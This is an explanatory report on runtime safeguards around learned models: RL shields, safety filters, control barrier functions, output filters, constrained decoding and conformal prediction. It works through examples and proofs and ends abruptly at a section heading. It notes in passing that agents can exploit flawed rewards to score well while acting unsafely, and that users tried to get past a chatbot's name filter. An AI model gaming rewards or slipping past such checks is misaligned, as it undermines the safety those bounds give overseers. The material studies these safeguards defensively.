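# Guarantees placed around learned models by shields, output filters, constrained decoding and conformal prediction

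## What does it mean to put a guarantee around a learned model?

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples or trial and error rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Examples include large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, and models that steer vehicles or label photographs. An external bound is any mechanism outside such a model that restricts the model's output or its effects. It may block an action, substitute another one, withhold a finished text, or make some texts impossible to produce. The specification is the precise statement of what the bound must enforce. Shields, output filters, constrained decoding and conformal prediction are four such bounds, and they differ considerably in what can be proved about them.

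### What training provides

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and this list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A classifier maps an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, to a label from a fixed list, usually by computing a score for each label.

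A reinforcement-learning agent learns by acting in an environment, and the standard model of that environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a numerical reward for each such step. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is a reward and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This report calls a rule about forbidden text an output rule, to distinguish it from a policy in this sense.

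In each case, training improves performance on the data or situations at hand. Learning theory extends this result to new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. Outside that distribution, a model can fail even when it was capable of learning the right rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in models that write out their reasoning step by step. Such a model can fit its training data by relying on text from outside the current subtask, a shortcut that a bias toward simple solutions favours over the true rule. The shortcut fails when that text changes.

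*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) illustrates the problem. It describes models trained on data that paired particular tokens with particular roles, then tested on prompts that reversed the pairings. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the training pairings had no exceptions. Models with a larger vocabulary passed however consistent the pairings had been, so varied data can help a great deal. But telling the models apart required a purpose-built test, and a test covers only the inputs its designers thought to include. Inspecting a network's internals cannot yet replace testing, because researchers understand little about which internal representations let a network generalise (*Information Structure in Mappings*, 2025).

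In reinforcement learning, an untrained agent explores more or less at random, so it tries harmful actions several times before it learns to avoid them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that a hand-written reward may omit some detail, and the agent can then score well by behaving unsafely. Even with a correct reward, trained agents struggle in states unlike those they met in training.

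### Bounds that need not understand the network

An external bound constrains a model's output without solving any of these problems. Aerospace engineers call this approach run time assurance. A small, verified component sits between an unverified controller and the machine, and overrides the controller when safety requires it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, stress that this component ignores the main controller's inner workings. Verifying it therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when the controller changes. They also caution that the arrangement should increase confidence in a system and does not excuse using a controller that nobody trusts.

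Older engineering uses the same reasoning. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites control rods that fall into a nuclear reactor by gravity when active control is lost, and relief valves that open at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise. The paper applies the idea to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Its proof assumes the model might return any action and shows that the surrounding software blocks every forbidden effect.

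A shield is a runtime component that allows an agent's safe actions and blocks or replaces the others. Control engineers call it a safety filter when states and actions are continuous. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent controls the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at up to two litres a second could make the tank overflow. It finds this limit by planning ahead with an environment model, which describes how the world responds to actions. In this example, the model consists of the known ranges of inflow and outflow.

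An *output filter* is a program that reads a model's text and passes or blocks it. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up, and 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* found the same for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Asking the chatbot to read "reyam divad" from right to left did not get around the block. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the cause was a hard-coded filter that acted on the model's output before users saw it.

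A filter makes an error when it lets a forbidden output through (a missed violation) or blocks an output that the specification permits (a false refusal). Whether a given result is an error depends on the specification. The ChatGPT filter made no error if the rule was never to print the name "David Mayer", but if the aim was to keep invented, damaging claims about real people out of the replies, then every harmless question about a David Mayer that ended in an error message was a false refusal.

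Constrained decoding acts while the model is generating text, whereas an output filter checks the finished text. At each step it removes every token that cannot lead to valid text, so that, as Modular's *Structured outputs* explains, the model can only continue in a valid way. Programmers use it to get replies that other software can read, such as an order form with the right fields in the right places. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported in 2024 that a model with this feature matched complex schemas (templates for structured data) in 100% of its tests, compared with less than 40% for an earlier model without it. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to handle schemas better, so not all of the gain is due to the constraint.

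Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It does not forbid any particular answer. The method uses a calibration set, made up of examples with known answers that were kept out of training, to determine how large the sets of answers must be. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate it with photographs of a fox squirrel, where harder pictures get longer lists of possible labels. Stanford University's *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021) describes how the Post used the method in the 2020 presidential election to show a range of likely final totals for each candidate while votes were still being counted.

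### Origins

These ideas developed in separate fields. In computer security, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce. A monitor is a program that watches actions as they happen and can stop the next one. Control engineers already had Simplex, an architecture in which a simple controller, certified in advance, backs up an advanced one. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years earlier. A related system went into F-16 fighters in 2014. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 it pulled a student pilot's plane out of a dive after he had passed out in a turn. *Shield Synthesis* (2015), by Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, showed how to generate a shield automatically from a short list of properties without examining the design it guards, and two years later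 Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning. Conformal prediction came from the theory of random sequences that Vladimir Vovk studied under Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) traces the first papers, by Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others, to 1998 and 1999, the now usual "split" version to 2002, and the first book to 2005. Work on both runtime monitoring and conformal prediction continues. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds on Simplex, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes runtime assurance among its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

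### Four strengths of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for promises of very different strength. The strongest is that no run of the system ever violates the specification. The water-tank shield has this guarantee, and so does Moon and Varshney's software, whose proof covers every sequence of actions a model could emit. Krasowski and colleagues call these hard guarantees and consider them necessary wherever failure would be disastrous.

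Under a weaker guarantee, the probability of a violation in any one run is at most some small number δ. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes systems guaranteed to meet their specification from systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. The chance of at least one violation can grow with the number of runs. If δ is one in a thousand and the runs are independent, the bound allows about a 63% chance of at least one violation in a thousand runs. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, regulators count a failure as extremely improbable when its probability is one in a billion.

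Conformal prediction offers a rate that holds on average over random draws of data. For an error rate α and n calibration examples, Angelopoulos and Bates state it as

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With α = 0.1 and 500 calibration examples, the coverage lies between 90% and about 90.2%, however bad the underlying model is. This probability is an average over both the calibration examples and the new case, so it does not apply to any particular case or group of cases. Suppose four-fifths of photographs are easy and their prediction sets always contain the right label, while the sets for the other fifth contain it half the time. Average coverage is then 90%, but someone who has only hard photographs gets 50%.

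The last kind of claim is a measured rate with no theorem behind it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on trained classifiers that guard a chatbot against attempts to extract harmful information. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard test set and 26.05% in a harder one. Both measurements are sound, but they differ by a factor of seventeen, so a user could not have predicted either rate from the other. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, which is encouraging, but this result is also measured rather than proved.

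Moon and Varshney rank guarantees more coarsely, as empirical, distributional or universal. Their distributional level covers claims about a stipulated distribution of inputs, so it can include both a bound on the probability of violation in a run and an average over draws of data. These are worth distinguishing because a shield's probability bound depends on its environment model, whereas conformal coverage depends on how the calibration data relate to the new case.

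### Three questions to put to any guarantee

**What does the specification forbid?** A hard guarantee is worth little if it covers the wrong property. Moon and Varshney's proof can rule out an unauthorised payment, because software can recognise a payment as an action, but they place truthfulness outside its scope. A system can also satisfy a specification without being useful. Bloem and colleagues give the example of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road, with three rules: the lights are never both green, both turn red for an emergency vehicle, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. A device that keeps both lights red forever obeys all three rules but lacks permissiveness, the amount of safe behaviour that a bound leaves untouched. For this reason, Bloem and colleagues also require a shield to change the output only when it must,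 and as little as possible.

Each guarantee depends on assumptions about the world or the data. For a shield, the environment model has to cover what the real system can do. Hobbs and colleagues say that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system departs significantly from its model. Moon and Varshney assume that every outside effect passes through the interface they checked, and they mention a Linux flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade as an example of what can lie beneath such an interface. Conformal prediction needs exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint probability. Election-night data violate this assumption because the first results tend to come from small communities with more in-person voting. The Post's modellers therefore had to assume that shifts since 2016 in counties with complete counts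 would recur in similar counties, and they checked this against every presidential election from 1992 on. In *Election modeling in 2024*, Cherian, Bronner and Candès again used conformal intervals for the November 2024 election, by then combined with a model of the vote-counting process.

**What does the system do when no permitted output exists?** Schneider's monitors stop the program. That is acceptable for a program about to leak a file, but a traffic light has to show something at every moment, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves the agent at least one action, provided the environment behaves as the model allows. Other designs hand over to a fail-safe controller that takes the system somewhere safe, for example by braking a car to a standstill or flying a fixed-wing aircraft in a circle known to be clear. ChatGPT's name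 filter ended the conversation. In conformal prediction, the problem appears as long lists of labels. A model whose scores are noise still reaches 90% coverage by returning a large random selection of the possible labels.

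## How does a shield keep an agent out of forbidden states?

At every step, a shield separates the actions that still leave the agent a way to obey the specification from those that may not. Alshiekh and colleagues work out this division before the agent takes its first step. They treat safety as a game between the agent and its environment, solve the game, and store the solution as a table that the shield consults. Their hot-water tank example is small enough to follow from the rule to the finished shield.

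### From a rule to an automaton

The construction starts with a rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It adds operators such as G ("at every moment") and X ("at the next moment") to ordinary logic. A moment in the tank example lasts one second, and the whole specification reads

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

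∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open).

The first line forbids running dry or overflowing. The other two express the three-second rule, which requires the valve to keep its new setting for two more seconds after it closes or opens.

These are all safety properties, which means that a run that breaks one does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can repair the violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with the requirement that a delivery drone eventually reach its destination. No finite flight violates that requirement, because the drone might still arrive, however long it has been wandering. The basic construction does not cover such properties.

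A standard algorithm translates the formula into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads an observation and an action at each step and then moves to a new state. When the sequence breaks the rule, the automaton enters an error state. The tank's automaton must track whether the valve is open or closed and how long ago it last switched. It distinguishes only three bands of water level: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99.

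### A coarse model and a game

An environment model, separate from the rule, describes how the water level responds to the valve. Alshiekh and colleagues call this model an abstraction and write it as a second automaton. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and the household draws off 0 to 1. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 when it is closed. The model must include everything the real tank can do, though it may also include things that never happen.

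The shield's model of the environment contains no probabilities and leaves out anything irrelevant to the rule. For example, the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level in some unknown way, but the model does not include the heater. These omissions can make the model far simpler than the environment. In an experiment with the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent learned from raw screen images, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had picked up.

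The next step combines the two automata into a game. Each game state pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the model. In each turn the environment picks the next observation, the agent picks an action, and both automata move. The agent loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state. It wins if play goes on forever without reaching that state, or if the environment makes a move that the model excludes, which sends the game to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state. Without the second condition, the environment could always win by doing something impossible, such as filling the tank in one second. The tank's game has 602 states when all the error states are merged into one and all the paradise states into another.

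Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a drone that wind sometimes pushes off course to show what it means to treat the environment as an opponent. In a Markov decision process, each push has a probability, but in the game the environment chooses whether to push. A rare gust therefore counts as much as a common one. This makes an absolute guarantee possible, but it can also make the shield very cautious.

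### Working backwards from the overflow

The winning region is the set of game states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, an algorithm starts with the set of states that already violate the rule. It then adds every state where, whichever action the agent takes, the environment can respond with a move that leads into the set. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The states outside the set form the winning region.

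The calculation for the tank is short enough to do by hand. The table gives the levels, in whole litres, at which the environment can force a violation, depending on how much time must pass before the valve can switch again.

| Seconds the valve must still keep its setting | Valve open: overflow possible from | Valve closed: tank may run dry from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 2 | 96 | 2 |
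| 3 | 94 | 3 |

Each compulsory second of inflow can add 2 litres, and each compulsory second without inflow can remove 1. Switching the valve commits the agent to three seconds, so the limits on switching are in the bottom row. The agent may open the valve only at 93 litres or less and close it only at 4 litres or more.

The table also shows why the shield must act so early. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 95 litres. The level may be 97 after one second and 99 after two, which still breaks no rule. By then, no permitted action is left, because closing the valve would break the three-second rule and leaving it open may cause an overflow. A mechanism that stepped in only at the last moment would be too late. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control and applies the same idea to conversation. An assistant that tells someone to heat food in a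 bowl should specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user has put the wrong one in the microwave.

The shield also uses the worst case when the tank is nearly empty. Closing the valve at 3 litres may do no harm, since perhaps nobody will draw water for the next three seconds. The shield still blocks the action because, in the model, somebody could draw water in that time.

### Listing safe actions or correcting the chosen one

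With the winning region W in hand, reading off the shield takes one more step. Let g be the current game state, l the latest observation and δ the function that gives the next game state. The safe actions are then

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

A preemptive shield gives the agent the list of safe actions before the agent chooses. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice against the list and substitutes a safe action if the choice isn't on it. Könighofer and colleagues call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. If the agent submits a ranking of several actions, a post-posed shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

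Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several popular ones have versions that do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that builds the shield from a model and a safety property, then marks each action as allowed or forbidden at every training step. Post-shielding works with any controller, including one already trained without the shield.

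Krasowski and colleagues classify the mechanisms by what they do to the action. They start with a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the software has verified that action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The function may equal 0 for a safe action, but it must never equal 1 for an unsafe one.

*Masking* restricts the choice itself. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a, the masked policy is

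π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s),

where the sum runs over the verified actions a′. Suppose a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is unsafe. Masking removes it and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4.

*Replacement* lets the agent choose and then swaps an unverified action for a verified one. The substitute can be a random draw from the safe actions or the output of a fail-safe controller. It need not resemble what the agent wanted. *Projection* instead looks for the verified action closest to the agent's choice, by solving

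minimise dist(a, â) over â, subject to φ(s, â) = 1.

This requires a meaningful distance between actions. Steering angles have one, but "pick up the box" and "open the door" do not.

Suppose a steering command can range from −1 to 1, but only values from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe. If the agent proposes 0.8, projection returns 0.5, while replacement might return 0 or any other safe value. For masking on a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues scale the full range down to the safe one, so 0.8 becomes 0.4. Their formula also changes 0.2, which was already safe, to 0.1, and it works only if both ranges are boxes with the same centre. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) pick the nearest safe input as a rule of thumb, but they consider it an open question which substitute is best in the long run.

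### Why the shield is correct, and on what condition

The proof of correctness is by induction. The game starts in the winning region. From every state in that region, and for every observation the model allows, at least one action keeps the game in the region, because otherwise the environment could force a violation and the state would not be a winning one. The shield permits only such actions. The game therefore never leaves the region, the agent always has a permitted action, and the specification automaton never reaches its error state. If the starting state lies outside the winning region, no shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues say the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirements.

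Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only when it must. If the shield blocks action a, the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps after a, using only moves that the model allows. The shield cannot rule out an environment that matches everything observed so far and gives each of those moves a positive probability. In that environment, taking a creates a nonzero chance of a violation whatever the agent does afterwards, so the shield cannot safely permit a.

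Both proofs apply to the model, not to the actual tank. If the inflow can reach 3 litres a second, the shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank may receive 9 litres in the next three seconds and overflow. Because of the paradise state, the game counts as won and every action counts as safe once the shield observes something that the model excludes. A shield built exactly to this recipe therefore stops restricting the agent just when its model has proved wrong. Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to define a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region, and a fallback for observations outside the model would serve the same purpose.

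If the inflow never exceeds 1 litre a second, the agent could safely open the valve at up to 96 litres, but the shield blocks this at 94 litres or more. The shield is still minimally interfering in the sense of the proof, because its model allows a faster inflow. A narrower model would let the shield permit more actions, but the agent could reach a forbidden state if the model left out an inflow that can actually occur.

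### Invariant sets and control barrier functions

Cars and aircraft have continuous positions and speeds, so engineers cannot list every state in a table. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe the continuous version of the winning region. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that is not itself a failure, from a safe set, which contains only states from which the system can avoid failure for ever. A drone flying towards a wall too fast to avoid hitting it is in the constraint set but not in any safe set.

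The property that makes a set safe is controlled invariance. Write the next state as f(x, u, d), where x is the current state, u the control input and d a disturbance such as wind. A set Ω is robustly controlled-invariant if some control rule π satisfies

f(x, π(x), d) ∈ Ω for every x in Ω and every disturbance d within the assumed bounds.

If Ω also contains no failure states, a controller that follows π from inside Ω never fails. It is usually easy to find some set like this but hard to find a large one. A robot standing still in a static room is in such a set, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may not want a robot that never does anything. The largest such set, which they call the maximal safe set, permits a "perfect" filter that overrides an input only if the input could take the system out of the set immediately. This is the continuous form of minimal interference.

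Alshiekh and colleagues mention a car heading for a cliff, and some numbers make the idea concrete. Let the car travel at v = 20 metres a second, with brakes that can slow it by at most b = 5 metres a second every second. It needs v²/(2b) = 40 metres to stop. If d is the distance to the edge, define

h = d − v²/(2b).

Here h is the distance the car has to spare. The set of states with h ≥ 0 is controlled-invariant, because full braking keeps the car inside it.

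A function like h can also serve to build a filter. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: under mild conditions, a system stays in the set where h ≥ 0 exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the boundary, where h = 0. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which is far too strict, since it forbids the car from getting any closer to its limit. Ames and colleagues instead let h shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left. For a system of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, h is a control barrier function if

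sup over u ∈ U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)) for every x in the region considered.

The expression in square brackets is the rate at which h changes under input u. U is the set of inputs the machine can produce. The designer chooses α, a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Any sufficiently smooth controller whose inputs satisfy the inequality keeps the system in the set, provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. Conversely, if the set is closed and bounded, the same gradient condition holds, and some controller can keep the system inside, then h is a control barrier function on that set.

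The filter takes the input k(x) that the learned controller wants and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is projection, with the barrier inequality as its safety test. For the car, take α(h) = h. The inequality then requires braking of at least b(1 − h/v). At 60 metres from the edge, h is 20 and the car need not brake. At 50 metres, h is 10 and the filter requires braking of at least 2.5 metres per second squared, half the maximum. At 40 metres, it requires full braking. The filter therefore intervenes gradually, whereas the tank's shield either permits an action or blocks it.

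Ames and colleagues note that if noise or a small modelling error pushes the system just outside the safe set, enforcing the same inequality drives it back in. This helps if the system crosses a lane boundary, but not if it goes over a cliff, because it can't recover from the fall.

Finding h is the difficult part. For the car, the distance d alone would not work as h. Its rate of change is −v however hard the driver brakes at that instant, so a fast car close to the edge fails the inequality. Krasowski and colleagues note that moving obstacles make h even harder to find.

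### Checking a plan at run time

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could reach after the proposed action, under every disturbance the model allows. This requires no search for a formula. The set may also include states the system could not reach. The software then checks that the set contains no failures and that the system can remain safe afterwards. Hamilton-Jacobi methods compute the safe states in advance, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

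Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid that computation by searching for one safe plan at a time. At each step, their filter looks for a sequence of N inputs that meets three conditions: the states predicted by the model obey the constraints, the inputs are within the machine's limits, and the last predicted state lies in a terminal set where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Among these plans, the filter picks the one whose first input is closest to what the agent proposed. It applies only that input, then plans again at the next step.

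For the car, the terminal set could be the states in which it is stopped short of the cliff. If the agent proposes to accelerate, the filter searches for a plan that begins with that acceleration and ends with the car stopped before the cliff. If such a plan exists, the filter allows the acceleration.

If the search finds no full-length plan, the filter continues towards the end of its last successful plan, solving the problem again over the remaining steps. If N steps pass without a new full-length plan, the system has reached the terminal set and the known controller takes over. This argument requires an accurate model. Wabersich and Zeilinger also give a version for models learned from data, which tightens the constraints to allow for uncertainty and guarantees safety only with a chosen probability. Moving obstacles also cause difficulty, because a place that is safe to stop now may not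 be safe later.

Several other filters also rely on a backup prepared in advance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) puts three of them into a common framework and directly compares how permissive they are, using their filter-inactive sets, the conditions under which each filter does not change the original controller's actions.

All of these methods work only if a safe input exists at every step. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check this before deployment for shields with continuous states and actions. They prove that the check is possible even for rules that depend on the past, such as a ban on going round in circles.

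### How the cost grows

Solving a safety game takes little computation once the game has been built. The backward pass takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, according to Könighofer and colleagues. Alshiekh and colleagues needed less than a second to compute the tank's shield and two seconds to compute one for a robot in a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs.

But the graph grows very quickly. Its states are combinations of specification states and model states, so a longer rule or an extra model variable multiplies their number. Three variables with 100 values each give a million combinations, and five give ten billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Krasowski and colleagues are more pessimistic about the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, which they consider applicable only to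 small discrete problems because the computation needed to construct the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states. The linear estimate concerns a different stage, since it applies only to a graph that has already been built.

Dividing a continuous space into cells leads to the same growth. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. Splitting each variable into just ten intervals would give a trillion cells. Computing one plan at a time is appealing because it avoids this, but it requires solving an optimisation problem at every control step.

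A designer who uses a grid also has to choose the cell size. Corsi and colleagues built shields for a simulated wheeled robot whose state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. Shrinking the position cells from 0.10 to 0.06 units, along with using finer cells for heading and controls, raised the preparation time from about 3 minutes to 19. Coarse cells are still safe, because the method forbids a whole cell if any part of it is forbidden, but they block gaps that the robot could have used.

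One way to keep the problem small is to leave out irrelevant features, as in the *Seaquest* shield. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) instead split the problem into submodels that share information where they meet, and compute the submodels' shields in parallel. Their agents see only part of the state, which can make exact computation impossible even in principle.

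### Rules that change at run time

A shield computed in advance enforces the rule its designers wrote down. A robot exploring an unknown building keeps discovering obstacles, and each one adds a rule. Recomputing the shield every time may take too long, and preparing one for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible. Corsi and colleagues count 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements for the coarsest grid in their experiment, which has 400 position cells that may or may not contain an obstacle.

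They compute one small shield for each cell in advance and combine the relevant ones when the robot sees which cells are blocked. The combined shield permits an action only if every small shield permits it. This can leave the robot with no permitted action, for example when one obstacle allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The algorithm therefore removes such states, then removes any action that might lead to them, and repeats until every remaining state has a safe action. This is the same backward pass as in the water tank example, but it runs on a much smaller graph because the small shields have already ruled out most of the moves.

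Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the robot's field of view as an obstacle, so that a shield never relies on unseen ground being clear. As the robot moves, the software computes a new shield for the new view. If the robot is outside the region that the new shield can protect, it keeps using the old shield until the software computes one that covers its position. They prove that switching shields this way always leaves the robot a safe action, provided the obstacles do not move.

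In 70 random navigation problems for each grid size, combining shields was up to five times faster than recomputing them. Each update still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, while the simulated robot chose a new action every tenth of a second, so a real robot with the same computer would often have to wait for its shield. The simulated robot never hit anything, as the proof guarantees, but it sometimes got stuck and made no further progress.

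Sometimes the assumptions about the environment change instead of the obstacles. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes those assumptions into the specification, alongside the guarantees the agent must meet. The software checks for observations that contradict an assumption. When it finds one, it repairs the specification with a method that learns logical rules from examples, then synthesises a new shield. The specification can include goals the agent must eventually reach as well as states it must avoid, so the shield is also meant to prevent the agent from staying safe by never making progress.

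## What can a shield promise when some risk is allowed?

A classical shield, like the one for the water tank, blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely that harm is. When outcomes depend on chance, this may leave few actions allowed. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tried such a shield on a 5-by-3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. It allowed only 2% of the moves of an agent that maximized only reward. In other settings, no policy can avoid all risk. A taxi in traffic, for example, always runs some risk of a collision, and Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, suggest limiting that risk to 0.5% instead of forbidding it.

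A specification that allows some risk sets a limit ν on the probability, measured at the start of a run, that the run ever reaches a bad state. The environment model is now a Markov decision process with known probabilities.

### Judging each action by itself

Jansen and colleagues call their mechanism a δ-shield. For each action a in the current state, it uses a number val(a). This is the probability of eventually reaching a bad state if the agent takes a and then always chooses the safest action available. Let optval be the lowest of these numbers in that state. The shield permits the actions

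{a : δ · val(a) ≤ optval},

where the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5 an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one. If the safest action carries a 2% risk, the ceiling is 4%, but if every action is dangerous and the safest carries 30%, the ceiling is 60%.

The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without one. However, if optval is zero, any δ above zero lets only risk-free actions pass, which makes the δ-shield as strict as the classical one. Heck and colleagues therefore also test an additive version, which compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio.

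In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute these values while the agent is on its way to its next decision, and they look only a fixed number of steps ahead. They note that the probability of a violation over an unlimited future is often one. They also describe a version with a fixed limit on risk, which falls back on the safest action when no action meets the limit. With a short horizon, the agent can still end up in a state where every action is likely to break the rule.

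All these shields evaluate an action from the current state, without counting the risks the agent has already taken. To keep the computation manageable, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) make the same simplification in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

A three-stage example from Heck and colleagues, recast here as a drone's flight, shows what can go wrong. At each of the first two stages, the drone can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash or a detour with none. The third stage, landing, carries an unavoidable 10% risk. The total risk is 10% with two detours, 19% with one shortcut and 27.1% with two. If the limit is 20%, the drone can take one shortcut but not two.

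At both stages, val is 0.19 for the shortcut and 0.1 for the detour. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits both shortcuts, and the total risk exceeds the limit. With δ above about 0.53, it blocks both, although the drone could take one without exceeding the limit. No value of δ permits exactly one shortcut, and the error grows with the length of the flight. With ten shortcuts before the landing, δ = 0.5 would allow a total risk of about 69%.

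A shield can also let an agent exceed the risk limit in a single step. Suppose the limit is 25%, the safest action carries exactly that risk, and another action carries 50%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the second action. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which the δ-shield fails in this way.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

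For the drone, the right rule is to permit the second shortcut only if the drone did not take the first. A shield therefore needs a memory. Heck and colleagues define a shield as any function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice to carry out. A choice here can be a probability distribution over actions, because many trained policies act partly at random. They then define two properties:

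- *Strong safety*: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded version of it reaches a bad state with probability at most ν.
- *Strong permissiveness*: if a policy already meets the limit without help, the shield never changes any of its choices.

At ν = 0 the classical shield has both properties, but Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield has both.

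The proof uses an example with ν = 0.5. The agent starts by moving to state L or state R, each with probability one half. In either state it can take a safe action, which ends the run well, or a fatal one, which leads to the bad state. An agent that takes the fatal action in both states always reaches the bad state. An agent that takes it in only one, whether L or R, reaches the bad state half the time, which is within the limit.

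Suppose the agent is reckless in both states and the run goes to L. If the shield blocks the fatal action there, it must also block it for the agent that is reckless only in L, because the two agents have behaved identically up to that point. If the shield permits the fatal action in L, it must interfere in R, since otherwise the agent that is reckless in both states would always reach the bad state. But then it also interferes with the agent that is reckless only in R. Both agents that are reckless in only one state met the limit, so the shield lacks strong permissiveness in either case.

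The example works for other limits with a small change to the numbers. For ν = 0.01, the run ends badly at once with probability 0.005, goes to L and R with probability 0.005 each, and otherwise ends well. Acting recklessly in one state then gives a risk of exactly 0.01, and acting recklessly in both gives 0.015.

The total risk depends on what the agent would do in every branch, but a run visits only one. A shield could calculate the total only if it could read the agent's entire policy, so more memory or computing power would not help. At ν = 0 the shield doesn't need the total, because a chance of harm in any one branch already breaks the rule.

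### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

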